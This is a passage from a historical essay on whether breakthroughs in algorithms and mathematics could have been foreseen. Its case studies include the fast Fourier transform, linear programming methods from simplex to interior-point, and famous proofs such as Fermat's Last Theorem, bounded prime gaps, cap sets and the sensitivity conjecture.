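The job went to Cooley, who had only recently joined. Garwin told him about a different problem, involving the spins of atoms in a helium-3 crystal, and Cooley learned about the nuclear tests later. "Like many others, I did not see the significance in this improvement," he writes, and he ranked it a little below his own research. Garwin kept telephoning him, and sometimes his manager, until Cooley finished the program.

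Cooley didn't plan to publish the algorithm right away. But a patent attorney who attended IBM's mathematics seminars suggested the company might patent it, so Cooley asked Tukey whether it was new. Tukey referred him to Good and other statisticians. IBM staff then decided to put the algorithm in the public domain, partly through the 1965 paper.

The participants disagree about some of this. Garwin says in an interview (Zorpette, 2024, *How the Designer of the First Hydrogen Bomb Got the Gig*) that the idea came from Good rather than Tukey, and that Cooley went to Princeton to discuss it. Cooley remembers only a few telephone calls and one exchange of drafts. Cooley's account of events is probably more reliable, because he wrote it 37 years earlier and both Garwin and Tukey checked it. But the 1965 paper gives some support to Garwin's claim about the origin of the idea, because it opens with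 Good's methods and presents its own as an application of them in a different form.

Garwin also persuaded IBM to give the program away, and he wrote to possible users himself. He told Zorpette that mostly "they weren't persuaded". IBM bought full-page advertisements in *Scientific American* to publicize the earthquake result. Cooley and Rader (1969), in *The 1968 Arden house workshop on fast Fourier transform processing*, report Garwin's conclusion that publication alone does not bring a vastly more efficient method into wide use.

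### Other people were close behind

Garwin estimates in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* (2022) that his efforts probably saved the world "a couple of years". This is a modest claim, given that people tend to overrate their own importance, and the number of others who had the method in the 1960s supports it.

Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, designed an FFT at almost the same time as Cooley because someone at the lab needed one. Roger Hockney used a form of it in 1965 to solve an equation from physics before seeing any of the FFT papers. Philip Rudnick, at an oceanography institute in San Diego, had programmed the version that Danielson and Lanczos published in 1942. Cooley heard of several more cases and was sure there were others.

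Gordon Sande, a student of Tukey's, derived another form of the algorithm after Tukey taught the basic idea in a course, so he was not an independent discoverer. But he never published his paper in its original form, which fits Merton's account of scientists holding back their work when someone else publishes first.

Most of these versions were not widely known. Welch described his only in laboratory reports. Rudnick told Cooley that he had not published because he only wanted a program to analyse his data. A count of published papers would therefore have understated how many people had the method.

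### What a watcher could have seen in 1960

In 1960, someone whose job was to anticipate advances in computing could have found the idea behind the fast Fourier transform in a library, in Runge and König's book, the 1942 paper or Good's 1958 article. These publications pass two of the three tests for a warning signal, since they existed and were accessible.

They fail the test of being specific enough to raise the odds. Nothing in 1960 distinguished the doubling step from the many other labour-saving tricks in old books on hand calculation, and even Lanczos's own textbook put it in a footnote. The literature was also useless for predicting when a breakthrough would come, since Runge and König's passage was as available in 1930 as in 1960.

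Demand, by contrast, grew as 1965 approached, and it focused on one particular calculation, the Fourier transform. By 1953 large transforms already took so much computing time that Tukey was developing a statistical method to avoid them, with Cooley as his programmer. Computers then became common enough for many people to run into the same obstacle, and converters gave them far more data to transform. The negotiations over nuclear tests gave governments a reason to want faster transforms too.

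The rediscoveries fit this explanation. Rudnick had ocean data to analyse, Welch had a colleague with a problem, and Hockney had an equation to solve. Few of the rediscoverers were looking for a general theory of algorithms. As demand rises, more people have a reason to work on the same bottleneck, so one of them is more likely to invent a way past it or find an old one.

It is hard to say how much warning this gave. Cooley's account of saturated computers describes 1965, and an observer in 1960 would have seen an earlier stage of the problem. If the signs were clear enough by then, the lead time was about five years. Demand can show that a better method would be valuable even when none exists, so it must also have produced false alarms. People presumably wanted faster methods for many of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson found had barely improved.

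Someone watching for breakthroughs could have narrowed the search by checking whether anyone had proved that the calculation needed N² steps, which nobody had. They could then have searched the old literature for that one calculation, which is far easier than reading all of it for anything important.

In 1948, L. H. Thomas, who had been Cooley's thesis adviser, had a large Fourier calculation to run on IBM punched-card machines. He went to the library, found Stumpff's handbook and generalized one of its methods into much the same algorithm that Good published ten years later. Thomas did not publish his until 1963. Garwin heard about it only when he asked Thomas, after Cooley had written the program.

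## Linear programming, where experts dismissed methods that later worked

The fast Fourier transform went unused because few people knew of it or needed it. In linear programming, experts knew of the methods that later succeeded but judged them not worth trying. In 1979 newspapers made the opposite mistake and announced a practical revolution that did not happen.

A linear program asks for the best way to use limited resources when every gain and cost grows in proportion to the amounts involved. Suppose a workshop earns $40 on each desk and $30 on each chair. A desk takes two hours of sawing and a chair takes one, with 16 hours available. Each takes an hour of painting, with 10 hours available, and the workshop can sell at most 8 chairs. With x desks and y chairs, the problem is:

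maximize 40x + 30y
subject to 2x + y ≤ 16, x + y ≤ 10, y ≤ 8, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

On a graph, each limit is a straight line, and the plans that satisfy all of them fill a five-sided shape. Plans with equal profit also lie on a straight line. If you slide that line towards higher profit, the last place it touches the shape is a corner, or an edge with a corner at each end, so there is always a best plan at a corner.

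The simplex method moves from corner to corner. Here it starts with no desks and no chairs. Desks earn more than chairs, so it first adds as many desks as the sawing time allows, which is 8 desks and $320. From there, each chair takes the sawing time of half a desk, so it adds $30 and loses $20. The total keeps rising until the painting hours run out, at 6 desks and 4 chairs, for $360. Any further chair would replace a whole desk and lower the total, so the method stops.

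This shape has only five corners, but the number of corners rises steeply as problems get larger. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, gives the example of assigning 70 people to 70 jobs, which can be done in more than 10^100 ways. A computer checking a billion of them a second since the Big Bang would not have finished.

### Why Dantzig rejected the corner walk

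George Dantzig was a mathematical adviser to the US Air Force, which wanted a faster way to plan training, supply and deployment. In the summer of 1947, he first thought of moving along the edges, but he rejected the method because a path around the outside of a shape with so many corners seemed bound to be long and indirect. In *Origins of the Simplex Method* (Dantzig, 1987), he writes that anyone considering it for practical use would have dismissed it as "a very stupid idea without merit". He began looking for routes through the interior instead.

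He came back to the edges because his doctoral thesis had taught him to draw such problems differently, with each option as a single point. Suppose a foundry wants the cheapest metal that is 40% tin, and can melt together any of these alloys:

| Alloy | Tin | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $6 |
| B | 30% | $3 |
| C | 50% | $4 |
| D | 60% | $8 |
| E | 80% | $9 |

We can plot each alloy with tin content on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical axis. Any blend of two alloys lies on the straight line between them. If we start with A and E, a blend with 40% tin costs $7.29. B is the alloy furthest below the line from A to E, so it replaces A, and the price falls to $4.20. C is furthest below the new line, so it replaces E, and the price falls to $3.50. No alloy lies below the line from B to C, so an equal mix of B and C is the cheapest blend with 40% tin.

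In this picture the method looks efficient. Most options are overpriced and lie well above the bottom edge of the cloud of points, so the method never selects them. Dantzig guessed that a problem with m requirements would take about m swaps. The foundry problem has two requirements, the tin content and the total weight, and it took two swaps. He also estimated that if each swap brings in an average amount of the new ingredient, the excess cost falls by a factor of a thousand in fewer than 7m swaps.

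Then he noticed that he had reinvented the method he had rejected. When the same problem is drawn the first way, each pair of alloys is a corner and each swap is a move along an edge.

That autumn he arranged a test of the method on the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet. The problem had 77 variables and took 120 person-days to solve by hand, according to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). Dantzig says his group took nearly a year to realize how powerful the method was. Around 1952, Alan Hoffman's group at the National Bureau of Standards compared the simplex method with proposals from two other mathematicians, John von Neumann and Theodore Motzkin, and found that it clearly performed best.

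### Four papers that nobody followed up

Four people had published on special cases of optimizing under linear limits before Dantzig worked on it: Joseph Fourier in 1824, Charles de la Vallée Poussin in 1911, Leonid Kantorovich in 1939 and Frank Hitchcock in 1941. All except Kantorovich proposed moving along the edges. Dantzig found none of this work when he searched the literature in 1947. He later found no evidence that any of the four had influenced the others, or that other mathematicians had taken any interest. One reason may be that people thought systems of inequalities with more than three variables were impractical to solve. Kantorovich's proposal was also neglected in the Soviet Union, and the West learned of it only in 1959.

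These papers are precursors, but they would have been poor warning signals. The surprise in 1947 was how few corners the method visits on realistic problems. None of the papers could have shown this, because someone had to run the method on large problems to find out, and the first digital computers were only just being built.

Dantzig learned more from a conversation with von Neumann on October 3, 1947. When Dantzig described his problem, von Neumann lectured him for an hour and a half on its mathematics. Von Neumann had just finished a book on game theory and suspected that game theory and linear programming were equivalent. Someone who relied on published work on linear programming would have missed this connection, as Dantzig had.

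After Dantzig first presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians, the eminent Harold Hotelling objected, "But we all know the world is non-linear." Von Neumann answered that people whose problems fitted the axioms should use the method and others should not. Dantzig later agreed that the world is non-linear, but found that linear inequalities could approximate most of the non-linear relations that planners meet.

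### The false alarm of 1979

The simplex method had no guarantee of speed. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner of a distorted cube. With 50 variables, the cube has 2^50 corners, about a million billion. Theorists wanted a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of digits in the data. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan found one by adapting the ellipsoid method of his compatriot Naum Shor.

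The ellipsoid method looks for any point that satisfies all the limits:

1. Draw an ellipsoid (an ellipse in any number of dimensions) big enough to contain a solution if there is one.
2. Test its centre. If the centre satisfies every limit, stop.
3. If it breaks a limit, cut the ellipsoid in half through the centre, parallel to that limit, and discard the half that cannot contain a solution.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and go back to step 2.

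To find the best plan for the workshop, one can add a requirement such as "profit of at least $350" and keep raising the amount. The method must finish because each ellipsoid is smaller than the last by a known ratio, and the number of digits in the data determines the smallest region that can hold a solution.

That ratio also makes the method slow. With two variables the area shrinks by 23% at each step, but with 100 variables the volume shrinks by only 0.5%. Narrowing the search a thousandfold in each of 100 directions means cutting the volume by a factor of 10^300, which takes about 138,000 steps. By Dantzig's rule of thumb, the simplex method would solve a problem with 100 requirements in about 100 steps. The slower method is hardly any faster on easy problems, because a cut through the centre removes the same share of the volume however easy the problem is.

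*Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026), a history published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, traces how the news spread. A Soviet journal printed Khachiyan's four-page paper, without proofs, in February 1979. In May, a blurry photocopy reached a conference in Germany, where the American computer scientist Eugene Lawler helped translate it. He mailed copies to about a dozen colleagues, hoping one of them would check it. In July, Péter Gács and László Lovász worked out the missing proofs in a couple of days.

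Replication lag is the time between one group's discovery and another group's independent reproduction of it. Here it was about nine months, counting from October 1978, when the journal received the paper. It took almost all of that time for the paper to reach people who could read it.

Newspapers then confused the result with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities and which linear programming alone cannot solve. *The Guardian* implied that Khachiyan had solved it. *The New York Times* put the discovery on its front page and suggested that it could affect secret codes. Dantzig received calls from "virtually every department of government". In MIT Technology Review's obituary of Khachiyan, someone who worked at IBM at the time recalled hearing that the company's chief executive had asked his research groups to assess the result. A 1980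 article, *Linear Programming is a Shrinking Watermelon and Optimality is a Black Hole*, called Khachiyan's method "a new contender for the throne".

Many specialists tried to turn it into a practical method and failed. By April 1981, Dantzig was calling it "hopelessly slow". People who had taken the theoretical breakthrough as a sign that a practical one was near were wrong, but they could find that out quickly by writing a program and running it.

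Specialists disagreed even about how surprising the theoretical result was. Dantzig told *Science* that he felt stupid for not having seen it. Bixby says it was not unexpected, because theorists already knew that for any linear program there is a short proof that a target is achievable or a short proof that it is not. Problems with that property have often turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms.

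The result did give some indication of what came next, because it proved that a polynomial-time guarantee was possible. Five years later, somebody found a method that had the guarantee and was also fast in practice.

### Through the interior

A barrier method keeps away from the edges by adding a penalty for coming close to them. For the workshop, it maximizes

40x + 30y + M × [ln x + ln y + ln(16 − 2x − y) + ln(10 − x − y) + ln(8 − y)]

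where ln is the natural logarithm and M sets the strength of the penalty. Each bracketed amount is the distance left before the plan hits a limit. As that distance approaches zero its logarithm heads towards minus infinity, so the best point stays inside the shape. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, compares this to an invisible fence that gives a dog a stronger shock the closer it gets to the boundary.

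Reducing M moves the best point along a smooth curve from the middle of the shape to the best corner:

| Penalty strength M | Desks | Chairs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 2.45 | 2.14 | $162 |
| 100 | 3.88 | 2.73 | $237 |
| 10 | 5.67 | 3.80 | $341 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 4.00 | $358 |
| Approaching 0 | 6 | 4 | $360 |

On a large problem, this takes far fewer steps than visiting corners, but each step takes more computation because the computer has to solve a system of equations about as big as the problem itself.

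The idea was old by 1984. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch proposed it in an unpublished manuscript in 1955. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed it in a prize-winning 1968 book, mainly for harder, non-linear problems. They noted that it would also work on linear programs, but did not pursue this because they thought the simplex method would beat it. In the Soviet Union, Ilya Dikin published a closely related method in 1967, which rescales the problem at every step so that the current point has room to move. Two groups in the United States proposed Dikin's method again in 1986, before anyone there realized that he had published it.

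Wright (2005) writes in *The interior-point revolution in optimization* that barrier methods were widely used on non-linear problems in the 1960s, but using them on linear programs was "unthinkable" because the simplex method was so dominant. In the 1970s other techniques replaced them even on non-linear problems, and by the early 1980s almost everyone considered them obsolete.

Experts at first had good reasons to dismiss barrier methods. Fiacco and McCormick's program performed poorly on many applications. Computers had too little memory to solve large systems of equations directly, and nobody had a good rule for how fast to reduce M. Shanno argues that the theory was ahead of the tools. Memory then became cheap, and programmers learned to arrange large systems of equations so that most of the entries stay zero and need no work. The original objections weakened, but experts still had a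 low opinion of barrier methods.

### Karmarkar's claim, and who had it first

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Labs, published an interior method with a much better guarantee than Khachiyan's. At each step, the method redraws the shape so that the current point is at the centre, moves in the direction that improves the objective fastest, and then undoes the redrawing. He said it solved problems 50 times faster than the simplex method.

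He raised the figure to 50 or 100 times in a lecture in Boston in 1985. Shanno reports that many in the audience were sceptical and quite annoyed. At the same meeting, Margaret Wright presented her group's proof that, for suitable penalty strengths, Karmarkar's method is a special case of the barrier method. Theorists then published many papers with new guarantees, and several groups started writing programs.

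Testing the claim of a 50-fold speed-up took much longer. AT&T kept announcing strong results without publishing them, and developed KORBX, a package that came with an eight-processor supercomputer and cost millions of dollars. When results appeared in 1989, Shanno and two colleagues ran their own interior-point program, OB1, on the same problems, and the comparison did not favour KORBX.

By 1994 both approaches could solve problems that had once seemed intractable. According to *Theory and Practice for Interior-Point Methods*, a commentary from that year, interior methods were better on many very large problems in which most of the coefficients are zero. This claim is far narrower than Karmarkar's, but it means the specialists who had dismissed interior methods for linear programs were wrong.

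AT&T obtained a patent in 1988 and told Shanno's group that it covered all interior-point methods, although Fiacco and McCormick's book has a chapter called "Interior Point Algorithms". Shanno's group could not afford to challenge the patent. They eventually helped the makers of CPLEX, a commercial solver, add what they called a "barrier" method, because the patent did not use that word. According to a member of the KORBX team, the package ran Dikin's method from 1967. Shanno was a competitor and hardly neutral, but the publication dates support him on who came first.

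### How separate jumps made a trend

While the theorists argued, linear programming software kept improving. According to Bixby's history, the largest number of constraints a program could handle rose from 45 in 1953 to 101, 255, 512 and finally 1,024 in the early 1960s. It doubled roughly every two years through a handful of separate releases, most of which came with a new computer.

By the early 1980s specialists thought that the simplex method had matured and that only faster machines would help. Bixby calls this belief "totally wrong". He measured the CPLEX solver, which he helped to create, from 1988 to 2004:

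| Source of the speed-up | Over 16 years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3,300 times | 66% |
| Faster machines | 1,600 times | 59% |
| Both together | 5.3 million times | 163% |

The yearly averages make progress look smoother than it was. The basic algorithms hardly changed from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, then many improvements arrived around 1990. Bixby gives Karmarkar some of the credit, including for improvements to the simplex method, because his work revived interest in the whole subject. One of the most important improvements was using the dual simplex method, a variant that approaches the answer from outside the problem's limits, as a general-purpose solver. Carlton Lemke had proposed the method in 1954.

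The figures also favor algorithms, because Bixby ran three methods on every problem and counted only the fastest. Gains from algorithms and machines are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Newer processors gain speed mostly by doing many things at once, which interior methods can exploit but the simplex method mostly cannot. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* therefore finds that newer hardware helps interior methods much more. An algorithm that looked poor on the machines of 1968 can owe much of its later success to hardware.

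Two big theoretical questions remained open until November 24, 2026, when OpenAI released papers that settled both, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. One paper proves that some shapes have corners so many edges apart that no simplex method that moves only along edges can run in polynomial time. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says that experts had been divided on this and that most would not have bet either way. She expects little practical effect because real solvers don't follow the edges so strictly.

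The other paper gives an algorithm whose number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the data contain. There was public warning of this result nine months earlier. In February, Natura (2026) proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that short enough routes to the best corner exist if the path may also leave the edges, and pointed out that a method for finding such routes would settle the question.

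### What the experts' doubts were worth

Experts doubted the methods of 1947 and 1984, which succeeded, and the method of 1979, which failed in practice. Their doubt alone was a poor guide to whether a method would work, although three cases are far too few to calculate how often such doubt is right.

The reasons for the doubt were more informative. In 1947 Dantzig relied on geometric intuition, and a different drawing of the same problem changed his mind within months. No one had yet timed the method on a large problem, so his first opinion was worth very little. The doubts about Khachiyan's method deserved a lot of weight because they soon rested on repeated attempts to make it work on the computers of the time and on the problems people wanted to solve.

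The doubts of 1984 are the hardest to judge. Experiments also supported them, but these were more than a decade old and mostly concerned non-linear problems. Karmarkar's audience had good reason to distrust a large commercial claim that outsiders could not check. Its members were right to doubt that his method was 50 times faster in general, but anyone who concluded that the simplex method had no serious rival was wrong.

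In 1983, asking specialists when anyone had last tested barrier methods on linear programs, and on what kind of computer, would have been more useful than asking whether they thought the methods were promising. The answer would have justified a new trial, but not a forecast that the methods would work, because asking the same question would also have turned up other abandoned methods, and there is no record of how many of those would have failed again.

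## Famous proofs and the partial results that came before them

Nine months before the linear programming result, Natura pointed out exactly what was still missing. Mathematicians call this kind of result a reduction. It proves that solving one problem would also solve another. Reductions came before several of the most famous proofs of the past forty years. They are unusually specific warnings because they show which obstacle remains. The wait for someone to remove that obstacle has ranged from ten days to half a century.

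### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The first successful proof uses elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as y² + y = x³ − x².

Take a prime p, treat numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of p, and count the solutions of that equation. Then multiply out this infinite product:

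q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² … × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)² …

| Prime p | Solutions of the equation | p minus solutions | Number in front of q^p in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns agree for every prime. The product is a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A curve that matches a modular form in this way is called modular. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

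For a long time the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture had no known connection to Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1975 Yves Hellegouarch attached an elliptic curve to a hypothetical solution of Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey argued that the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ) would be too unusual to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what Frey's argument still needed, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. From then on, a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, even just for the large class of curves called semistable, would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

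Ribet's theorem had publicly established that a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But almost all mathematicians thought the conjecture was out of reach of existing methods, so they could just as easily conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem was hopeless. Andrew Wiles, at Princeton, took Ribet's result as a reason to start work on the conjecture. He spent about seven years on it and told almost nobody, so his colleagues knew of this route to a proof but not that anyone was pursuing it.

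Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Cambridge on June 23, 1993. By September, checking had exposed an error. He spent the next year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and on September 19, 1994 he saw that a method he had abandoned supplied the missing step. Until then, even specialists who knew the whole argument could not tell whether the proof was weeks from completion or had failed.

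### The Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked about three-dimensional spaces that are finite and have no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, must the space be a sphere, apart from stretching and bending? (This sphere is the three-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface.)

In 1982 Richard Hamilton proposed letting the space smooth itself out. His Ricci flow changes all distances over time according to

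∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

where g records the distances and Ric measures curvature. It works somewhat like heat spreading through metal, with the curvature evening out as the heat would. Hamilton proved that if this curvature starts out positive everywhere, the space becomes perfectly round, which settles Poincaré's question for those spaces.

Other spaces can pinch apart first. A round three-dimensional sphere of radius r shrinks to a point in time r²/4, so one of radius 10 lasts 25 units. But if a thin neck of radius 1 joins two such spheres, the neck pinches off in about half a unit, forming a singularity, where the equation breaks down. Hamilton's remedy, called surgery, was to stop just before the pinch, cut the neck, cap both ends and restart. For this to work, he had to know every form a singularity could take and show that the cuts would not pile up endlessly. He published a long study of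 singularities in 1995, so specialists knew what the obstacle was at least seven years before anyone overcame it.

Grigori Perelman removed it in two steps. In November 2002 he posted *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, which introduced quantities that change in only one direction as the space flows, and so limit what can go wrong. According to *Notes on Perelman's papers*, Hamilton had dealt with flows that never become singular, but only by assuming that their curvature fades at least as fast as 1/t, and Perelman did without that assumption. The spaces in Poincaré's question do become singular, so he still needed surgery, which he handled in March 2003 in *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*.

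Researchers knew from Hamilton's programme where to look for a proof, but they would not have identified Perelman from the Ricci flow literature as the person most likely to complete it. His earlier work, which he cites in the 2003 paper, was in a different branch of geometry.

### Bounded gaps between primes

Near a large number x, the gap between one prime and the next averages about ln x, which is about 28 near a trillion. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many of these gaps equal 2. A weaker question is whether some fixed number, however large, bounds infinitely many of these gaps.

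In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım reduced the bounded gaps problem to a question about how evenly primes are spread. Apart from 2 and 5, primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and about a quarter of them have each ending. The last digit is the remainder after dividing by 10, and the same evenness should hold for other divisors. The level of distribution measures how large the divisors can be before this evenness stops holding on average. A theorem from 1965 guarantees a level of ½, which covers divisors up to roughly the square root of the primes, or a million for primes around a trillion. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım showed that any level above ½ would give bounded gaps. A level of 1, which Peter Elliott and Heini Halberstam had conjectured in the late 1960s, would give infinitely many gaps of 16 or less.

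The obstacle now had a number, ½. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, got just past it and proved that gaps of at most 70 million turn up forever. He managed this only for divisors without large prime factors, but a modified version of the 2005 method needed no others. Pintz (2014), in *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*, dates Zhang's decision to use such a version to July 3, 2012, and points out that a paper describing one had been online since February 2006. (Pintz co-wrote that paper, so he has an interest in the priority.)

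The remaining work was to shrink a pattern of numbers. The pattern n, n + 2, n + 6 gives three primes when n = 5 and again when n = 11. The pattern n, n + 2, n + 4 is unsuitable because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. The proofs show that if a suitable pattern has enough numbers, at least two of them are prime for infinitely many n. The gap between those two primes is at most the width of the pattern.

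| Date | Who | Positions in the pattern | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath, an open online collaboration led by Terence Tao | 632 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| 2014 | Polymath | 50 | 246 |

Maynard's method, which Tao found independently at the same time, works with any positive level of distribution, so he did not need to push further past ½. A lower level does give a larger gap. In 1947–48, Alfréd Rényi had already proved that a positive level exists. The obstacle that specialists had been watching since 2005 therefore blocked only one possible route, and they could have taken the other without learning anything new about how evenly primes are spread. Someone who followed only attempts to get past ½ would have had some warning of Zhang's proof but none of Maynard's, which Maynard had begun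 as a doctoral student.

### A primality test that undergraduates could follow

For years, specialists had expected a polynomial-time test for prime numbers. By 1976 they had a fast randomized test, whose chance of wrongly labeling a composite number as prime after k runs is below 1 in 4^k. By 1983 they had a test that used no randomness and ran in only slightly worse than polynomial time. *Favorite Theorems* (2004) paraphrases the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis, who in 1986 described primality as hanging from a cliff above polynomial time, its grip loosening every day.

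What nobody expected was an easy proof. Bornemann (2003), in *PRIMES Is in P*, traces it to an old fact about expanding (x − 1)ⁿ:

(x − 1)⁵ = x⁵ − 5x⁴ + 10x³ − 10x² + 5x − 1

(x − 1)⁶ = x⁶ − 6x⁵ + 15x⁴ − 20x³ + 15x² − 6x + 1

In the first line, 5 divides every coefficient between the ends. In the second, 6 does not divide 15 or 20. In general, n divides all the coefficients between the ends exactly when n is prime. But for a 100-digit number the expansion has about 10^100 terms, far too many to check. Around 1999 Manindra Agrawal and Somenath Biswas, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, used this fact to build a randomized test for primes, but it was slower than the existing one.

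Two of Agrawal's undergraduates then looked at a shortened version, treating x^r as 1, x^(r+1) as x and so on, which folds the whole expansion into r terms. This made the check fast, but composite numbers might now pass it. They kept the 1 in (x − 1) and varied r. Two more undergraduates, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, took this further in their bachelor's project, "Towards a deterministic polynomial-time primality test", submitted in April 2002. On July 10 they and Agrawal instead fixed r and replaced the 1 with a series of other numbers. With a suitable r, only primes and powers of primes passed, and powers are easy to detect.

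They also had to show that a small enough r always exists. Étienne Fouvry had proved what they needed in 1985, in work connected with a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they came across his result through Google. They tried to follow his proof but gave up. On August 4 they sent their paper to fifteen experts, and one of them verified it the next day.

Granville writes in *It is easy to determine whether a given integer is prime* (2004) that most of the key ideas "were already in broad circulation". He thinks Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena succeeded partly because they were not number theorists and did not know what was supposed to be too difficult. A careful observer would have expected the theorem eventually, but would have had to read bachelor's projects in Kanpur to know in the spring of 2002 that it was close.

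### Cap sets, where the visible progress was on the wrong road

In the card game Set, each card has four attributes (colour, shape, shading and number), each with three options. Three cards form a set if every attribute is the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians wanted to know how large such a collection, called a cap set, can be with n attributes and 3ⁿ cards.

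In 1995 Roy Meshulam proved that a cap set contains at most about 1/n of the cards, and in 2012 Michael Bateman and Nets Katz improved this slightly. Both results used Fourier analysis, which treats the collection of cards as a sum of waves. Tao called this approach the conventional wisdom in *Simple Set Game Proof Stuns Mathematicians* (Quanta Magazine, 2016), and Grochow (2019) says in *New applications of the polynomial method* that such methods had dominated the field for half a century. Specialists disagreed about what the answer would be.

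On May 5, 2016, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach posted a short paper on the version with four options per attribute, using polynomials instead of waves. Within ten days, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had each adapted the argument to three options. They combined their work in *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression* (2016), which proves that a cap set has fewer than about 2.756ⁿ cards. With 200 attributes, the earlier bound is about 0.5% of the deck and the new one is 0.0000043%.

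Croot, Lev and Pach (2024), in *Past and Future of the Cap Set Problem*, give a version of the proof that Tao devised. Write each card as n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different cards form a set exactly when, for every attribute, their numbers add up to a multiple of 3. Let F be the product of the n factors

1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)²

where x, y and z are cards and only remainders after division by 3 count. F is 1 if every attribute adds up to a multiple of 3, and 0 otherwise.

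1. In a cap set, F is 1 only when x, y and z are all the same card.
2. Tao proved that a function like this takes at least as many simple pieces to build as there are cards. A simple piece is a function of one card multiplied by a function of the other two.
3. When F is multiplied out, the powers in each term add up to at most 2n. They are split between three cards, so at least one card has a share of 2n/3 or less.
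4. Grouping the terms by that share builds F from few pieces: at most three times the number of ways to choose n powers from 0, 1 and 2 with a total of 2n/3 or less.
5. Powers chosen at random average 1, so a total that low becomes exponentially rare as n grows.

For the ordinary game there are 15 ways to choose the powers, so the bound is 45 cards. The true answer is 20, but the bound gets much stronger with more attributes.

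Extrapolating from the results of 1995 and 2012 would have predicted another small gain from Fourier analysis, not the solution, even though those results look like a trend towards it. Polynomial methods had been prominent in related problems for about a decade, but Ellenberg had thought they did not work on cap sets. The first usable warning was the paper of May 5, which appeared at most ten days before the solution.

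The cap set bound settled another problem almost at once. Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Christopher Umans had already shown that a strong enough bound would prove a conjecture of Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi about overlapping sets. Gil Kalai pointed out on May 17 that such a bound now existed. Anyone who knew of the earlier result could have foreseen the conjecture's proof as soon as the cap set bound was proved.

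### The sensitivity conjecture

A Boolean function turns a row of yes-or-no answers into a single yes or no, as a bank might do with a loan form. Its sensitivity is the largest number of answers on any one form that would each flip the decision if changed alone. Computer scientists have several other measures of a function's complexity, including how many questions the bank must ask in the worst case. They had proved that each of these other measures is at most a fixed power of any other. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that the same relationship holds for sensitivity, but nobody could rule out functions whose other measures were exponentially larger than their sensitivity.

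In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial reduced this to a question about cubes: if more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube are coloured red, must some red corner have many red neighbours? Four mathematicians had shown in 1988 that some red corner must have at least about ½ log₂ n red neighbours, and they had an example where none has more than √n, rounded up. For a cube of 10,000 dimensions, the number that could be guaranteed was therefore between about 7 and 100.

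Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that the answer is always at least √n. In a slightly simplified form, which Shalev Ben-David posted in a blog comment, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mark each edge of the cube plus or minus so that every square face has an odd number of minuses. Write a number on every corner. Then replace each number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, reversing the sign of any that arrive along a minus edge.
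2. Do this twice. Each corner receives numbers from corners two steps away by two routes, which cancel. Only the n trips out and back survive, so every number comes back multiplied by n.
3. It follows that one replacement multiplies some labellings of the cube by √n and others by −√n. Each kind accounts for half of the 2ⁿ dimensions in the space of labellings.
4. Labellings that are zero on every uncoloured corner account for more than half the dimensions. Two such large families must overlap, so some labelling other than all zeros is in this family and is also multiplied by √n.
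5. Look at the red corner where that labelling has its largest number, ignoring signs. Its neighbours' numbers must add up to √n times as much, and none of them is larger, so the corner has at least √n red neighbours.

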